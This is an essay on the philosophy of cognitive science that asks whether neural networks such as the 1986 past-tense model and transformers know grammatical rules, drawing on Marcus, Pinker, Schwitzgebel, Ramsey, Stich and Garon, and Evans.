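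Some rules have to be built into a machine. If it had to read a rule before it could do anything, it would need another rule for applying the first one, and so on without end. Fodor and Pylyshyn took this point from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the tortoise.

The absence of a written rule from the 1986 network does not settle whether it has a rule. Marcus points out that a network can have a rule built into its wiring. If every input unit has a strong positive connection to its counterpart in the output and no other connections, the network copies whatever it receives, and its wiring diagram is essentially that of a copying circuit in a computer. Pinker and Prince called using networks to carry out symbolic rules "implementational connectionism", and trying to replace such rules altogether "eliminative connectionism". They thought Rumelhart and McClelland were attempting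 the latter.

### The argument from variables

Pinker, Prince and Marcus argued that the replacement fails. Berent and Marcus, in *No integration without structured representations*, a reply to a 2018 review by the linguist Joe Pater, restate the central argument, which comes to this:

1. English speakers can add *-ed* to any verb stem, whatever it sounds like.
2. Only a system that performs an operation on the variable "verb stem" can do that.
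3. The 1986 network performs no such operation.
4. So it lacks the rule that English speakers have.

Marcus supports the claim about speakers with the verb "outgorbachev". We can say that Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev even if we know no other verb that sounds like it. Berent and Marcus suggest that the rule extends even to a verb containing the last consonant of "Bach", which is not an English sound. But they admit that a linguist's unhurried judgement about such a form hardly shows that people extend the rule this far in ordinary speech, and that only a few experiments address the question.

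Nobody disputes the argument's description of the 1986 network. No part of the network represents the stem as a whole. The network reproduces a stem only because training has strengthened thousands of separate connections between features of the stem and the same features of the past tense. It therefore does not have the rule in the strongest sense, and Rumelhart and McClelland never said it did. The dispute is about whether English speakers have the rule in that sense.

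Marcus thinks this piecemeal copying explains why networks produce blends like "ated", which combine a changed vowel with a regular ending. A network that learns each sound change separately can make both changes in the same word, while a system that adds *-ed* to a copied stem leaves the stem unchanged. Children say "breaked" about ten times as often as "broked". A network that Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman built in 1993 had the opposite tendency, with blends making up 6.8 percent of its responses and forms like "eated" less than 1 percent. For preschool children, Marcus gives figures of less than 1 percent for blends and about 4 percent for forms like "eated".

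### Words and rules

Pinker and his colleagues developed the older idea of two mechanisms into what became known as the words-and-rules theory. *The past and future of the past tense* (Pinker and Ullman, 2002) defends this theory, which holds that irregular forms are stored in the mental lexicon, a part of the memory for facts, while a rule that joins stem and ending can compute the regular ones. To form a past tense, a speaker searches memory for an irregular form and uses the rule if there isn't one. The memory is associative, much like a network, which is why people sometimes offer "splang" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling".

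McClelland and Patterson replied in the same journal with *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. They argued that if a separate rule handles regular verbs, then neither the sound nor the meaning of a verb should affect its regular past tense, and brain damage should be able to destroy the rule while sparing the irregular verbs. They thought the evidence went against each of these predictions.

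The theory's main evidence on sound came from Sandeep Prasada and Pinker, who asked people to judge invented verbs. "Splang" seemed a more natural past tense for "spling", which sounds like "sing" and "ring", than "nast" did for "nist", which resembles no irregular verb. But "ploamphed" seemed no less natural than "plipped", although "plip" resembles many regular verbs and "ploamph" resembles none. McClelland and Patterson objected that the original ratings did favour verbs like "plip". Prasada and Pinker had removed the difference by subtracting people's ratings of the stems, reasoning that "ploamph" is an odd word in any tense. This correction may have removed a real effect.

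Albright and Hayes avoided the problem by inventing only stems that sound natural in English. They still found that people rated a regular past tense more highly when the verb belonged to a group whose members are reliably regular. One such group is verbs ending in a voiceless fricative, a hissing or breathy consonant like those at the end of "rush" and "laugh". Their collection had more than 300 of these verbs, all regular. The effect remained when they allowed for competition from irregular forms.

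On meaning, supporters of the words-and-rules theory pointed to verbs made from nouns. When someone puts a ring on a child's finger and asks what they just did, even three-year-olds answer "ringed", not "rang". Supporters explained this by saying that a verb made from a noun has no link to the stored irregular form. McClelland and Patterson cited experiments by Michael Ramscar, who put the invented verb "frink" into different stories. People usually gave "frank" when the story suggested a meaning like "drink", and were more likely to give "frinked" when it suggested a meaning like "blink". Whether they thought the verb came from a noun made no difference.

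The German plural ending *-s* was supposed to show that a rule can apply by default even if it is rare. Fewer than 10 percent of German nouns take this ending, but speakers use it for names, as in two "Thomas Manns". McClelland and Patterson replied that German speakers do not use it uniformly where the theory predicts it. Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa found that it was nearly universal only for surnames. First names can take other endings, so two girls called Ulrike can be two "Ulriken".

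Michael Ullman and colleagues had described a patient with damage to the front of the left hemisphere who produced 69 percent of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20 percent of regular ones. This looks like a damaged rule beside an intact memory. However, the regular forms in the test ended in longer clusters of consonants, which are harder to pronounce. Helen Bird and colleagues, who included McClelland and Patterson, studied ten patients with the same apparent pattern:

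| Task and list of verbs | Irregular correct | Regular correct |
|---|---|---|
| producing the past tense, original list | 37% | 20% |
| producing the past tense, lists matched for sound | 26% | 29% |
| reading aloud, original list | 44% | 24% |
| reading aloud, lists matched for sound | 41% | 27% |

Matching the lists removed the difference in the task that resembles Berko's, but not in reading. Bird and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to irregular forms, such as "ground" and "rose", that are also names of concrete things. They may be right, but they added this explanation after seeing the result.

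McClelland and Patterson's most original objection is that many irregular verbs are partly regular. Of the 181 on Pinker and Prince's list, 59 percent have a past tense ending in *t* or *d*, as regular verbs do. "Kept" has the regular ending and differs from "keeped" only in its vowel. In a single network, "keep" can use the same connections as regular verbs, while a few others adjust the vowel. If the form comes either from memory or from the rule, but never from both, its resemblance to regular verbs plays no part in producing it. Pinker and Ullman say irregular verbs arose when learners memorised a complex word whole instead of dividing it into stem and ending. This could explain why so many irregular verbs look half regular, but the resemblance would still play no part in how people produce them today.

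The reply seriously undermines the idea of a sealed-off rule that depends only on whether a word is a verb. It does less to undermine the claim that speakers can add *-ed* to any stem. The people in these experiments preferred some forms to others, but this does not mean they couldn't say "ploamphed". A speaker might have a completely general operation and still let sound and meaning influence when to use it. McClelland and Patterson accept that rules with graded strengths, combined with information about particular words, could fit all the evidence, and that experiments might be unable to distinguish such a theory from theirs.

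They also deny that full generality requires an operation on variables. They say a network can come very close to a categorical rule when a pattern has no exceptions, as with *-ing*. Marcus's experiment shows where one kind of network fails to do this.

### A network that copies only even numbers

Adding *-ed* to a stem involves copying the stem, so Marcus tested copying by itself. Suppose that someone sees these pairs of inputs and outputs:

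1010 → 1010

0100 → 0100

1110 → 1110

0000 → 0000

The people Marcus asked said that 1111 should follow 1111. But the examples are all even binary numbers, and 1111 is odd. Because every example ends in 0, the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits them just as well as copying all four digits, and it gives 1110. This is a small example of Kripke's problem.

Marcus gave the task to a network with four input units and four output units, one of each per digit, and three hidden units between them. He trained it only on numbers ending in 0. When he then gave it 1111, it generally produced 1110.

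The simple learning rule of the 1986 model is enough to show why. Imagine a network without hidden units in which all weights and thresholds start at zero. The correct value of the last output unit is 0 in every example, so this unit can be wrong only by being on. Each time that happens, the program lowers the weights from the active input units and raises the threshold. It never has a reason to do the opposite. Meanwhile, the last input unit is always off, and the program changes only the weights from active units, so the weight from the last input unit to the last output unit stays at zero. For the input 1111, the last output unit therefore receives

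net = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + 0

where none of the three trained weights is above zero. The threshold has risen, so the unit will most probably stay off. The first output unit has by now acquired a positive weight from the first input unit, which is what copying requires. But that is a different weight, and no step in the learning rule transfers its value to the last digit.

Hidden units do not help. Marcus trained his network by back-propagation, a method that works out from the errors at the output how to change the weights in every layer. For the weight from hidden unit *i* to output unit *j*, the change is

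Δw = η × (t − o) × g × a

Here η is a constant that sets the speed of learning, t is the correct value of unit *j*, o is its actual value, g is how steeply its output rises with its net input, and a is the activation of unit *i*. No other output unit appears in the formula. The change to a weight from an input unit is also proportional to that unit's activation, so the weights from an input unit that is always off never change. All the output units help to shape the hidden layer, but the weights from the hidden layer to each output unit are trained separately, and the examples train the last output unit only to be off. Marcus calls this training independence.

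In another experiment, Marcus found the same failure even though the unit for the last digit had been on during training. He added a fifth input unit that indicated whether to copy a number or invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He first trained the network to invert all sixteen numbers, so the last digit took both values, and then to copy only even numbers. The network still failed to copy 1111.

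In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998), Marcus concluded that the eliminative networks then in use could not learn to extend a universal relation outside the "space" of their training examples. He does not regard the answer 1110 as a mathematical error, since no example ended in 1. It is a problem only if people generalise differently, and his evidence that they do is weaker, because adults who see the four examples have been copying things all their lives, while the network was trained only on even numbers.

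Marcus's work with infants partly answers this objection. He and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables that followed one pattern, as in "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The infants then listened longer to new syllables that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to new ones that kept it, such as "wo fe wo". Since the syllables were new, the infants must have learned a relation between positions. This shows that infants can detect sameness, but it does not show that a child forms "walked" by an operation on the variable "verb stem".

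How much the result matters for the past tense depends on how a network represents sounds. The last sound of "rouge" is rare in English. If it never occurs in the training verbs, a network with a separate unit for each sound cannot copy it, for the same reason that Marcus's network could not copy the final 1. A network that represents sounds by their features may be able to copy it easily, because other sounds will have trained each of its features. The 1986 network used features, so training independence alone does not explain errors like "membled".

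Some later past-tense networks avoided the difficulty because their designers had built in copying. Mary Hare, Jeffrey Elman and Kim Daugherty presented a 1995 model as an alternative to rules, but it had fixed connections that passed the stem directly to a second, "clean-up" network. This network learned nothing, and suppressed the regular form whenever there was a strong irregular candidate. Marcus and Justin Halberda found that removing the hidden layer made little difference, but removing the clean-up network made the model produce far more blends than people do. Marcus concludes that the model contains the rule in its wiring.

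### Shared weights and attention

Marcus's proof applies to networks with separate weights for each position, which most later networks do not have. Kirov and Cotterell's encoder-decoder processes each sound in turn with the same weights, so what it learns about a sound at the beginning of a word can also affect how it treats that sound at the end. If such a network processed Marcus's numbers digit by digit, the first three digits would train the weights it needs to copy a final 1.

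This makes general copying possible but does not guarantee it. A network that keeps track of its position can still learn to write 0 at the end, because every example supports that too. Kirov and Cotterell's network also got some familiar vowels wrong, so it was not applying an exact copying operation to every stem.

Berent and Marcus cite further failures in networks with shared weights. João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake trained networks to carry out commands such as "jump left". A network that had learned "jump around left" and "walk around right" could carry out "jump around right". But when the training examples included no command containing "around right", accuracy on "jump around right" fell to 2.46 percent, although the network had learned "around left" and "right" separately. Sharing weights across positions had not given the network an operation that applied to left and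 right alike.

Transformers add a mechanism called attention. To produce the next symbol, the network gives each earlier position a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and combines information from those positions in proportion to their shares. If one position's share is close to 1, the network passes on a near copy of the information there. It uses the same weights whatever symbol occupies the position, so the position works much like a variable and the symbol like its value. This copying is much closer to the operation Marcus had in mind than anything in the 1986 network.

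But training independence can return at the output. A standard transformer has a separate output unit for each symbol in its vocabulary. If a symbol is never the correct output during training, back-propagation only makes it less likely, by the formula given above. Even if attention could select the right symbol in the stem, the network would still fail to write it. Designers can add a direct path from the selected input to the output, but that builds copying into the network, as Hare and her colleagues did.

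Recent results are similarly mixed. Pantelidou and colleagues had language models form plurals such as "mucumbers", which required the models to reproduce nouns they had probably never encountered. But the nouns consisted of familiar letters in familiar combinations, so the task did not test copying outside the training space. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues set a harder test, using invented Spanish verbs with unfamiliar sound alternations, and the transformers that did best on real verbs failed it.

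An attention mechanism can therefore carry out a general copying operation, but it can equally well carry out many narrower ones that depend on particular sounds. A trained transformer's weights determine which of these it has. A researcher could test for the general operation by keeping a sound out of verb stems during training, while letting it occur elsewhere, and then prompting the transformer for the past tense of a verb whose stem contains that sound.

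## Knowledge stored as dispositions in weights

A network keeps its weights when nobody is using it. Between one verb and the next, no unit in Rumelhart and McClelland's network needs to be on, so its activations need not contain any information about English. Whatever the network knows about the past tense, it presumably still knows between verbs, just as people who speak French still know French while they are asleep.

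Lasting knowledge of this kind resembles a disposition. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water, even if it never gets wet. Its molecular structure explains why it would dissolve, and philosophers call this structure the basis of the disposition. Similarly, the 1986 network is disposed to turn "walk" into "walked", and the basis of this disposition is its weights and the thresholds of its units. The activations that arise while it processes "walk" correspond to the dissolving of the sugar.

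In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) describes the basic kind of deep network, which has several layers and no separate memory, as acquiring a large set of input–output dispositions through training. A conventional computer fetches a stored item from memory and then operates on it, but in this kind of network the weights both store information and process it. All the network retains from a training example is a disposition to give the right output for that example. Training adjusts the whole set of weights to produce each disposition, ideally while preserving the other dispositions. New learning therefore always risks undoing old learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

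Shea adds that, to a first approximation, the right output for one group of inputs gives no information about the right output for another. This fits a network that labels pictures, since knowing the label for trains doesn't help it label cherries, but it fits regular verbs less well because they all form the past tense in the same way.

### Believing as a pattern of dispositions

Kripke's objection that people are also disposed to make mistakes applies to the 1986 network, which is disposed to produce "membled" for "mail" as well as "walked" for "walk". If knowing a rule consists of dispositions, something has to determine which of them count as errors.

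The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel developed a theory of belief that offers one answer in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. Gilbert Ryle had characterised belief by what a person is disposed to do, and Schwitzgebel added what the person is disposed to feel and think. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to go there for a beer, to be surprised if there is none, and to conclude that the guests will have something to drink. In *A dispositional approach to attitudes* (2013), he writes that having an attitude such as a belief mainly means having a set of dispositions that matches a stereotype closely enough and in the right respects. The stereotype usually comes from ordinary ideas about how people with that attitude behave. He compares believing something to having a personality trait, since an extravert generally enjoys parties but may dislike some of them.

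On this account, the stereotype makes "membled" an error. This standard comes from the people who attribute the knowledge and need not exist inside the network. A sceptic like Kripke's could still ask what fixes the stereotype, but that is a question about people and their words.

The account also allows for cases between believing and not believing. Berko's children could add the right ending to "bing" but usually not to "mot". It seems wrong to say that they either had the adult rule or lacked it, because they had many of the relevant dispositions but not all.

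Schwitzgebel writes about belief, and knowing a rule of grammar may be a different kind of state, but we can also imagine a stereotype for knowing the past-tense rule. It would include giving the right form for new verbs, finding "walk" odd in a sentence about yesterday, noticing one's own slips and perhaps correcting a child's. Kirov and Cotterell's network does the first very well but has no disposition to do the others. Even a perfect score on unseen regular verbs would bring it closer to the stereotype in only one respect.

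A standard objection to accounts of this kind is that listing dispositions does not explain them. In a play by Molière, a medical candidate says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power. It is not much better to say that a network gave "ricked" for "rick" because it is disposed to add *-ed* to new verbs. This explanation implies that "ricked" was no accident and that the network will probably treat similar verbs the same way. But it does not explain why the same network gives "slept" for "slip", and it would be equally true of a rule-based program with the same outputs.

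Schwitzgebel accepts that his account does not specify mechanisms, and considers this an advantage. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he criticises the rival view, representationalism, on which a person believes something when a representation with the right content plays the right causal role in their thinking. He argues that this view requires too many assumptions about how the mind is built, and that it is hard to specify which representations are supposed to play that role.

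This is a reasonable defence of a theory about what it means to believe something, but it leaves the explanation of behaviour to others. With a network, researchers can explain the behaviour because they can inspect all the weights. The 1986 past-tense model has far too many weights to follow by eye, so Rumelhart and McClelland included a miniature network in the same chapter.

### The rule of 78

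The miniature has eight input units and eight output units, numbered 1 to 8, with a weight from every input to every output. Each input pattern has three active units: one from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. That makes 18 patterns. The network has to repeat the first two units and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-7 becomes 2-5-8, and 3-4-8 becomes 3-4-7. Rumelhart and McClelland called this the rule of 78. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays as it is. The swap stands for the regular past tense, and the exception for an irregular verb.

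Copying the first two units is easy, so the interesting outputs are 7 and 8. We can choose their weights by hand, with all thresholds at zero. Output 7 could receive +2 each from inputs 1 and 4, −3 from input 7, +3 from input 8 and 0 from the rest, while output 8 receives the same weights with the signs reversed. A unit tends to come on when its net input is positive and stay off when it is negative.

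| Input pattern | Number of patterns | Net input to output 7 | Correct state of output 7 | Chance of error at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-4-7 (the exception) | 1 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | on | 27% |
| 7 with either 1 or 4 | 4 | 2 − 3 = −1 | off | 27% |
| 7 with neither | 4 | −3 | off | 5% |
| 8 with neither | 4 | 3 | on | 5% |
| 8 with either 1 or 4 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | on | 0.7% |
| 1-4-8 | 1 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | on | 0.1% |

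The net input has the right sign in all 18 cases. Output 8's net input is the exact opposite of output 7's, so its sign is right whenever output 7's is. Errors occur because the units are random, as in the full model. With the same logistic function at temperature 1, a unit turns on with probability 0.73 for a net input of 1, 0.27 for −1 and 0.05 for −3.

The weights of −3 and +3 carry out the swap. The two weights of +2 produce the exception, since only together can they outweigh the −3 from input 7. But each weight acts whenever its input unit is on, and 10 of the 18 patterns contain unit 1, unit 4 or both. In 1-5-7, a regular pattern, the +2 from input 1 offsets part of the −3 from input 7, so output 7 comes on wrongly about 27 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for 2-5-7.

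A list of the network's dispositions would contain both error rates, but as unrelated facts. The weights explain why the rates differ. They also explain why the exception makes 1-5-8 more reliable than 2-5-8. When input 8 is on, output 7 should be on, and the +2 pushes it in that direction. The dispositional account alone could not give this kind of explanation.

### The weights that training found

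Rumelhart and McClelland trained the miniature with the same learning rule as the full model, at a temperature of 15 and with thresholds fixed at zero. They published a table of its weights after several courses of training. The first column gives the weights after the network had learned only the exception and one regular pair, 2-5-8 and 2-5-7. The second gives them after it had learned the rule without the exception, and the third after it had practised both together for 500 rounds.

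| Weight into output 7 from | Exception and one regular pair | Rule without the exception | Rule with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 12 | about 0 | 71 |
| input 2 | 11 | about 0 | −28 |
| input 3 | 0 | about 0 | −29 |
| input 4 | 12 | about 0 | 70 |
| input 5 | 11 | about 0 | −28 |
| input 6 | 0 | about 0 | −28 |
| input 7 | 12 | −50 | −92 |
| input 8 | 11 | 51 | 106 |

The first and third networks both handle 1-4-7, but they do it differently. In the first, all three active inputs help turn on output 7, giving it a net input of 36. In the third, input 7 strongly inhibits output 7, but inputs 1 and 4 outweigh it, giving a net input of 71 + 70 − 92 = 49.

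Rumelhart and McClelland considered defining the representation of an association as the difference between the weights needed with it and those needed without it. They observed that a representation defined this way is "far from invariant". When the network has only one other pair to learn, adding the exception adds a weight of about 12 from each of the exception's three inputs. When the network also has to follow the rule, adding the exception changes all eight weights into output 7, and the change in the weight from input 7 is negative. The size of these changes depends partly on how long each network trained, but the change of sign does not.

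Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the third network on the two pairs alone, as they had the first network, then added the other patterns. After 20 rounds with two pairs, output 7 came on for 1-4-7 with a probability of 92 percent. After ten rounds with all 18 patterns, the weight from input 7 had fallen to −35, and the probability to 30 percent. The network now usually treated the exception as regular, like a child who says "comed" after months of saying "came". The probability was still only 37 percent after 40 rounds, but it was 96 percent after 500. The network adjusted to the exception mainly once it was making few mistakes on the regular patterns.

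In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Andy Clark, Stich (1994) asked when in its training a network starts to represent a pattern, and whether it represents the pattern better as it becomes more accurate. He pointed out that representation in a language of thought does not come in degrees, because a system either contains a given symbol or it doesn't. The question is easier for dispositions. The miniature network was disposed to get the exception right 30 percent of the time, then 37 percent, and eventually 96 percent, and there need not have been a moment when it acquired the exception.

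The trained weights look unlike the hand-built ones because they include negative weights from inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6. Much of this difference has no effect. Exactly one of inputs 1, 2 and 3 is always on, so adding 28 to each of their weights and subtracting 28 from the weights of both input 7 and input 8 leaves every net input unchanged. The same is true for inputs 4, 5 and 6. After both adjustments, output 7 receives 99 from input 1, 98 from input 4, −148 from input 7, 50 from input 8 and almost nothing from the others. These weights are roughly in the proportions 2, 2, −3 and 1. The trained solution is therefore nearly the same as the hand-built one, except that it depends less on input 8.

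This adjustment changes all eight weights without changing any disposition or error rate. Comparing two networks' weights one by one can therefore be badly misleading about whether they store the same thing.

The exception still affects its neighbours after training. For 1-5-7, the net input to output 7 is −49, so the unit comes on wrongly about 4 percent of the time. For 2-5-7, the net input is −148, and the unit comes on wrongly about once in 19,000 trials. These errors are rare because training has made the weights so large.

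The miniature also shows how a network can benefit from a rule that it does not store separately. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that a network of this size can reliably hold at most eight unrelated associations, because at most eight patterns over eight input units can be linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Yet it can learn all 18 patterns of the rule, because the right outputs for some follow from the right outputs for others. So the network cannot be holding 18 separate items, and Shea's approximation that each group of inputs has to be learned separately fails here.

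### An argument that such networks have no beliefs

Overlapping storage of this kind led three philosophers to a radical conclusion. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like certain networks, people have no beliefs at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs, as common sense understands them, are discrete states, each of which can cause an action or an inference while others remain inactive.
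2. Some networks store all their information in the same weights, with no separate part for any one item.
3. So these networks contain no beliefs.
4. So if the best theory of human memory describes such a network, people have no beliefs.

For the first premise, Ramsey and colleagues relied on how people talk. We say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense assumes that there is a fact about which belief he actually used, even if it is hard to discover.

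To illustrate the second premise, they trained a network, Network A, to classify 16 statements as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). They encoded each statement as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither statement was in its training set.

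Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same 16 statements plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of model, which stores each proposition as a separate node in a diagram, a programmer could add the new statement by adding a node. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new statement. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored proposition played a part in one of the network's answers. They added that countless different networks could store the information that dogs have fur without having anything in common that a theory of networks could describe.

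The comparison between Networks A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. Back-propagation normally starts from random weights. If Ramsey and colleagues used fresh ones for Network B, the two networks would probably have differed in many places even without a seventeenth statement. As the rule of 78 shows, two sets of weights can also look different throughout and still do exactly the same thing. Networks that store the same information might share something that becomes visible only after the right adjustment.

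Ramsey and colleagues argued about what would follow if human memory were like Network A, not that it is. They also limited the claim to networks proposed as theories of thinking, which excludes those proposed as descriptions of how the brain runs a more conventional program. They recognised that a new theory often corrects our ideas about something without showing that it doesn't exist. Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's account of the planets but still accepted that there were planets, whereas chemists concluded that there is no phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once supposed to release. Ramsey and colleagues thought that beliefs, like phlogiston, would turn out not to exist, but admitted that no general test separates the two kinds of case.

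They also considered other places a network might hold beliefs, such as the pattern of activation over its hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" was 21, 75, 73 and 12. They objected that an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing that statement, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it.

Another suggestion was that the belief is the disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that this disposition lasts, but denied that it is the right kind of cause. In Network A, the same weights underlie the dispositions to respond to different statements, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one disposition to be active while another is inactive. The dispositions therefore could not account for the difference between a Clouseau who reasons from his belief about the hotel and one who reasons from his belief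 about the train.

This objection is serious for anyone who accepts the first premise, but Schwitzgebel would reject that premise. He thinks representationalism has a problem because it is hard to say which stored representations produced an action. On his account, a person can believe that the hotel is closed without having a separate internal item with that content.

### Replies from Clark, Egan, and Forster and Saidel

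Clark's reply also concerns the first premise. As Stich reports, Clark argued in *Associative Engines* that ordinary people make no assumptions about the machinery behind a belief. When they say that someone has grasped a concept, they are crediting that person with an overall skill, which may depend on many unrelated mechanisms. Clark borrowed Daniel Dennett's idea that anything is a believer if we can reliably and extensively predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If that is all common sense requires, no discovery about weights could show that people lack beliefs.

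Clark accepted that, on his view, beliefs may not be causes in any straightforward sense. But two imaginary cases troubled him. One is a robot that looks up its response to each of hundreds of millions of situations in a table, and the other is a humanlike body that Martians operate by remote control. Both would be predictable in the right way, but neither seems to believe anything. So he added two conditions for having a concept: a being must be able to judge that it misapplied the concept in the past, and it must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept.

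Stich objected that his cat surely could not meet the first condition, although his family would insist that it has beliefs. He also thought that philosophers, including himself, should study what ordinary people think instead of making claims about it without evidence. The first condition would exclude the 1986 network, which cannot judge its own output, such as "membled". Clark's reply therefore defends human beliefs against the argument but does not imply that a past-tense network has beliefs.

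Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, agreed that common sense treats beliefs as internal causes, and more or less accepted that it treats them as discrete. (Strictly, she noted, nobody loses beliefs one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that callers can't reach him.) But she denied that a discrete cause needs its own separate part of the network. A state spread over many weights can still cause something, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument that it cannot.

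Her example was the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. She wrote that for a geneticist it is one thing with a distinct effect, although its chemical structure may have no special significance in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, because biochemists had already traced the disease in the 1950s to a change in one amino acid of haemoglobin, which is about as discrete as a chemical difference can be. But her general point does not depend on this example. A computer may scatter a document's sentences across its memory, as Ramsey and colleagues themselves acknowledged, yet a user can still delete one sentence and keep the rest.

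Egan also noted that children can explain behaviour by beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and that nothing suggests they have any opinion about how the mind stores those beliefs and desires. She concluded that common sense requires only that a person's own internal states cause what they do. The Martians' puppet fails this requirement, but a network could meet it. She suggested that a network's connection strengths and history of learning might explain the beliefs it has all the time, and that its current activations might explain the beliefs at work at a given moment.

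This is the dispositional view's division between weights and activations, with the added claim that the stored states are causes. Egan is right that a state can be spread out and still be a cause, but she does not fully answer the Clouseau example. If his beliefs about the hotel and the train are spread over exactly the same weights, something about the network still has to make it true that he used one belief and not the other, or the difference that common sense recognises would have no basis in him.

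Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel tried to show that a network can provide such a basis. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), they identified the argument's assumption that if the units and connections storing one item are active, every other item stored in them must be active too. They offered a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, it is very simple, and one can add or remove a single item even though its storage is distributed. Their critics can answer that whatever acts separately in such a network is not distributed in the sense Ramsey and colleagues meant.

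The hand-built network for the rule of 78 supports Forster and Saidel up to a point. For 2-5-7, inputs 1 and 4 are off, so the weights that produce the exception contribute nothing, although the same output unit handles both 2-5-7 and the exception. For 1-5-7, one of those weights does contribute, raising the net input from −3 to −1. In this network, then, it makes sense to ask whether a stored item played a part in an answer. Zeroing the weights from inputs 1 and 4 to outputs 7 and 8 would remove the exception and leave the rule intact.

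In the network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained, the exception has no weights of its own. Learning it changed every weight into output 7, including those from inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6, which are never on when the exception occurs. Whether the exception plays a part in the response to 2-5-7 depends on what the weights are compared with. It does if they are compared with the weights for the rule alone, since the net input falls from about −50 to −148 and the correct answer becomes more reliable. But in the adjusted version of the same weights, inputs 2 and 5 contribute nothing for 2-5-7, and the whole −148 comes from input 7.

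## Tacit knowledge as a shared internal cause

W. V. Quine asked what makes it true that a speaker has one set of rules and not another when the two sets agree on every possible input. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes his example of Danish schoolboys learning English. One school uses an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and another uses a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and in the end all the boys sound alike. Both grammars therefore fit what every boy says, even though each guides only the boys who learned it.

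The difference is easy to find in the schoolboys because they learned their rules in class. A child who learns English at home has no such lessons. Noam Chomsky held that the child knows a particular grammar without being able to state it. Quine asked what this claim added beyond saying that the grammar fits the child's speech, since an equivalent grammar would fit it just as well.

The past tense has a small problem of this kind. We can describe the regular ending with three rules, one for each pronunciation, or with one rule, "add *d*", and two adjustments of sound. One adjustment puts a vowel between consonants that are too alike, and the other makes the ending voiceless after a voiceless consonant. Both descriptions give the same past tense for every regular verb. A linguist may prefer the second because similar adjustments explain the plural endings of "cats", "dogs" and "horses". But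 a description's economy doesn't show that it is the one in speakers' heads.

### Evans's language of 100 sentences

Gareth Evans answered Quine in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using an invented language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

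A theory of meaning for this language consists of axioms, basic statements from which we can derive the meaning of each sentence. One theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Another has 20 axioms, one for each name and predicate, plus a general axiom about how names and predicates combine. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories.

Evans proposed that someone who tacitly knows the list has 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. Someone who tacitly knows the shorter theory has one disposition for each of the 20 words, and two of these work together whenever the person understands a sentence. Evans used "disposition" to mean a single underlying state responsible for a regular pattern of behaviour, not just the pattern itself.

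Because these states are causes, they should affect how people gain and lose the ability to understand sentences. Suppose someone learns an eleventh name from a single sentence. A person with a disposition for each word can immediately understand the name with the other nine predicates, while a person with a disposition for each sentence has nine more things to learn. Or suppose a brain injury destroys the state for the name *a*. All ten sentences containing *a* should become unintelligible to that person at once. A person with 100 separate dispositions could stop understanding *Fa* and still understand *Ga*.

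Evans therefore replies to Quine that equivalent theories agree on what the speaker can do now but not on how those abilities depend on one another. The same method could distinguish between the two descriptions of the regular past tense. If speakers use a general adjustment for voicing, damage to it should affect both "stopped" and "cats". If they have three separate rules for the past tense, they could lose the ending of "stopped" without any effect on plurals.

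### Davies's causal common factor

Martin Davies turned this idea into a general definition. In the shorter theory, the derivations of what *Fa* and *Ga* mean both use the axiom for *a*. On his definition, a system tacitly knows the theory if, wherever the theory's derivations share an axiom, the corresponding processes in the system share a causal common factor. Davies describes such a factor as "a component mechanism or processor" that mediates all the transitions in question (quoted in Budding 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). Davies calls a process causally systematic, relative to a pattern in its inputs and outputs, if one such factor explains every instance of the pattern.

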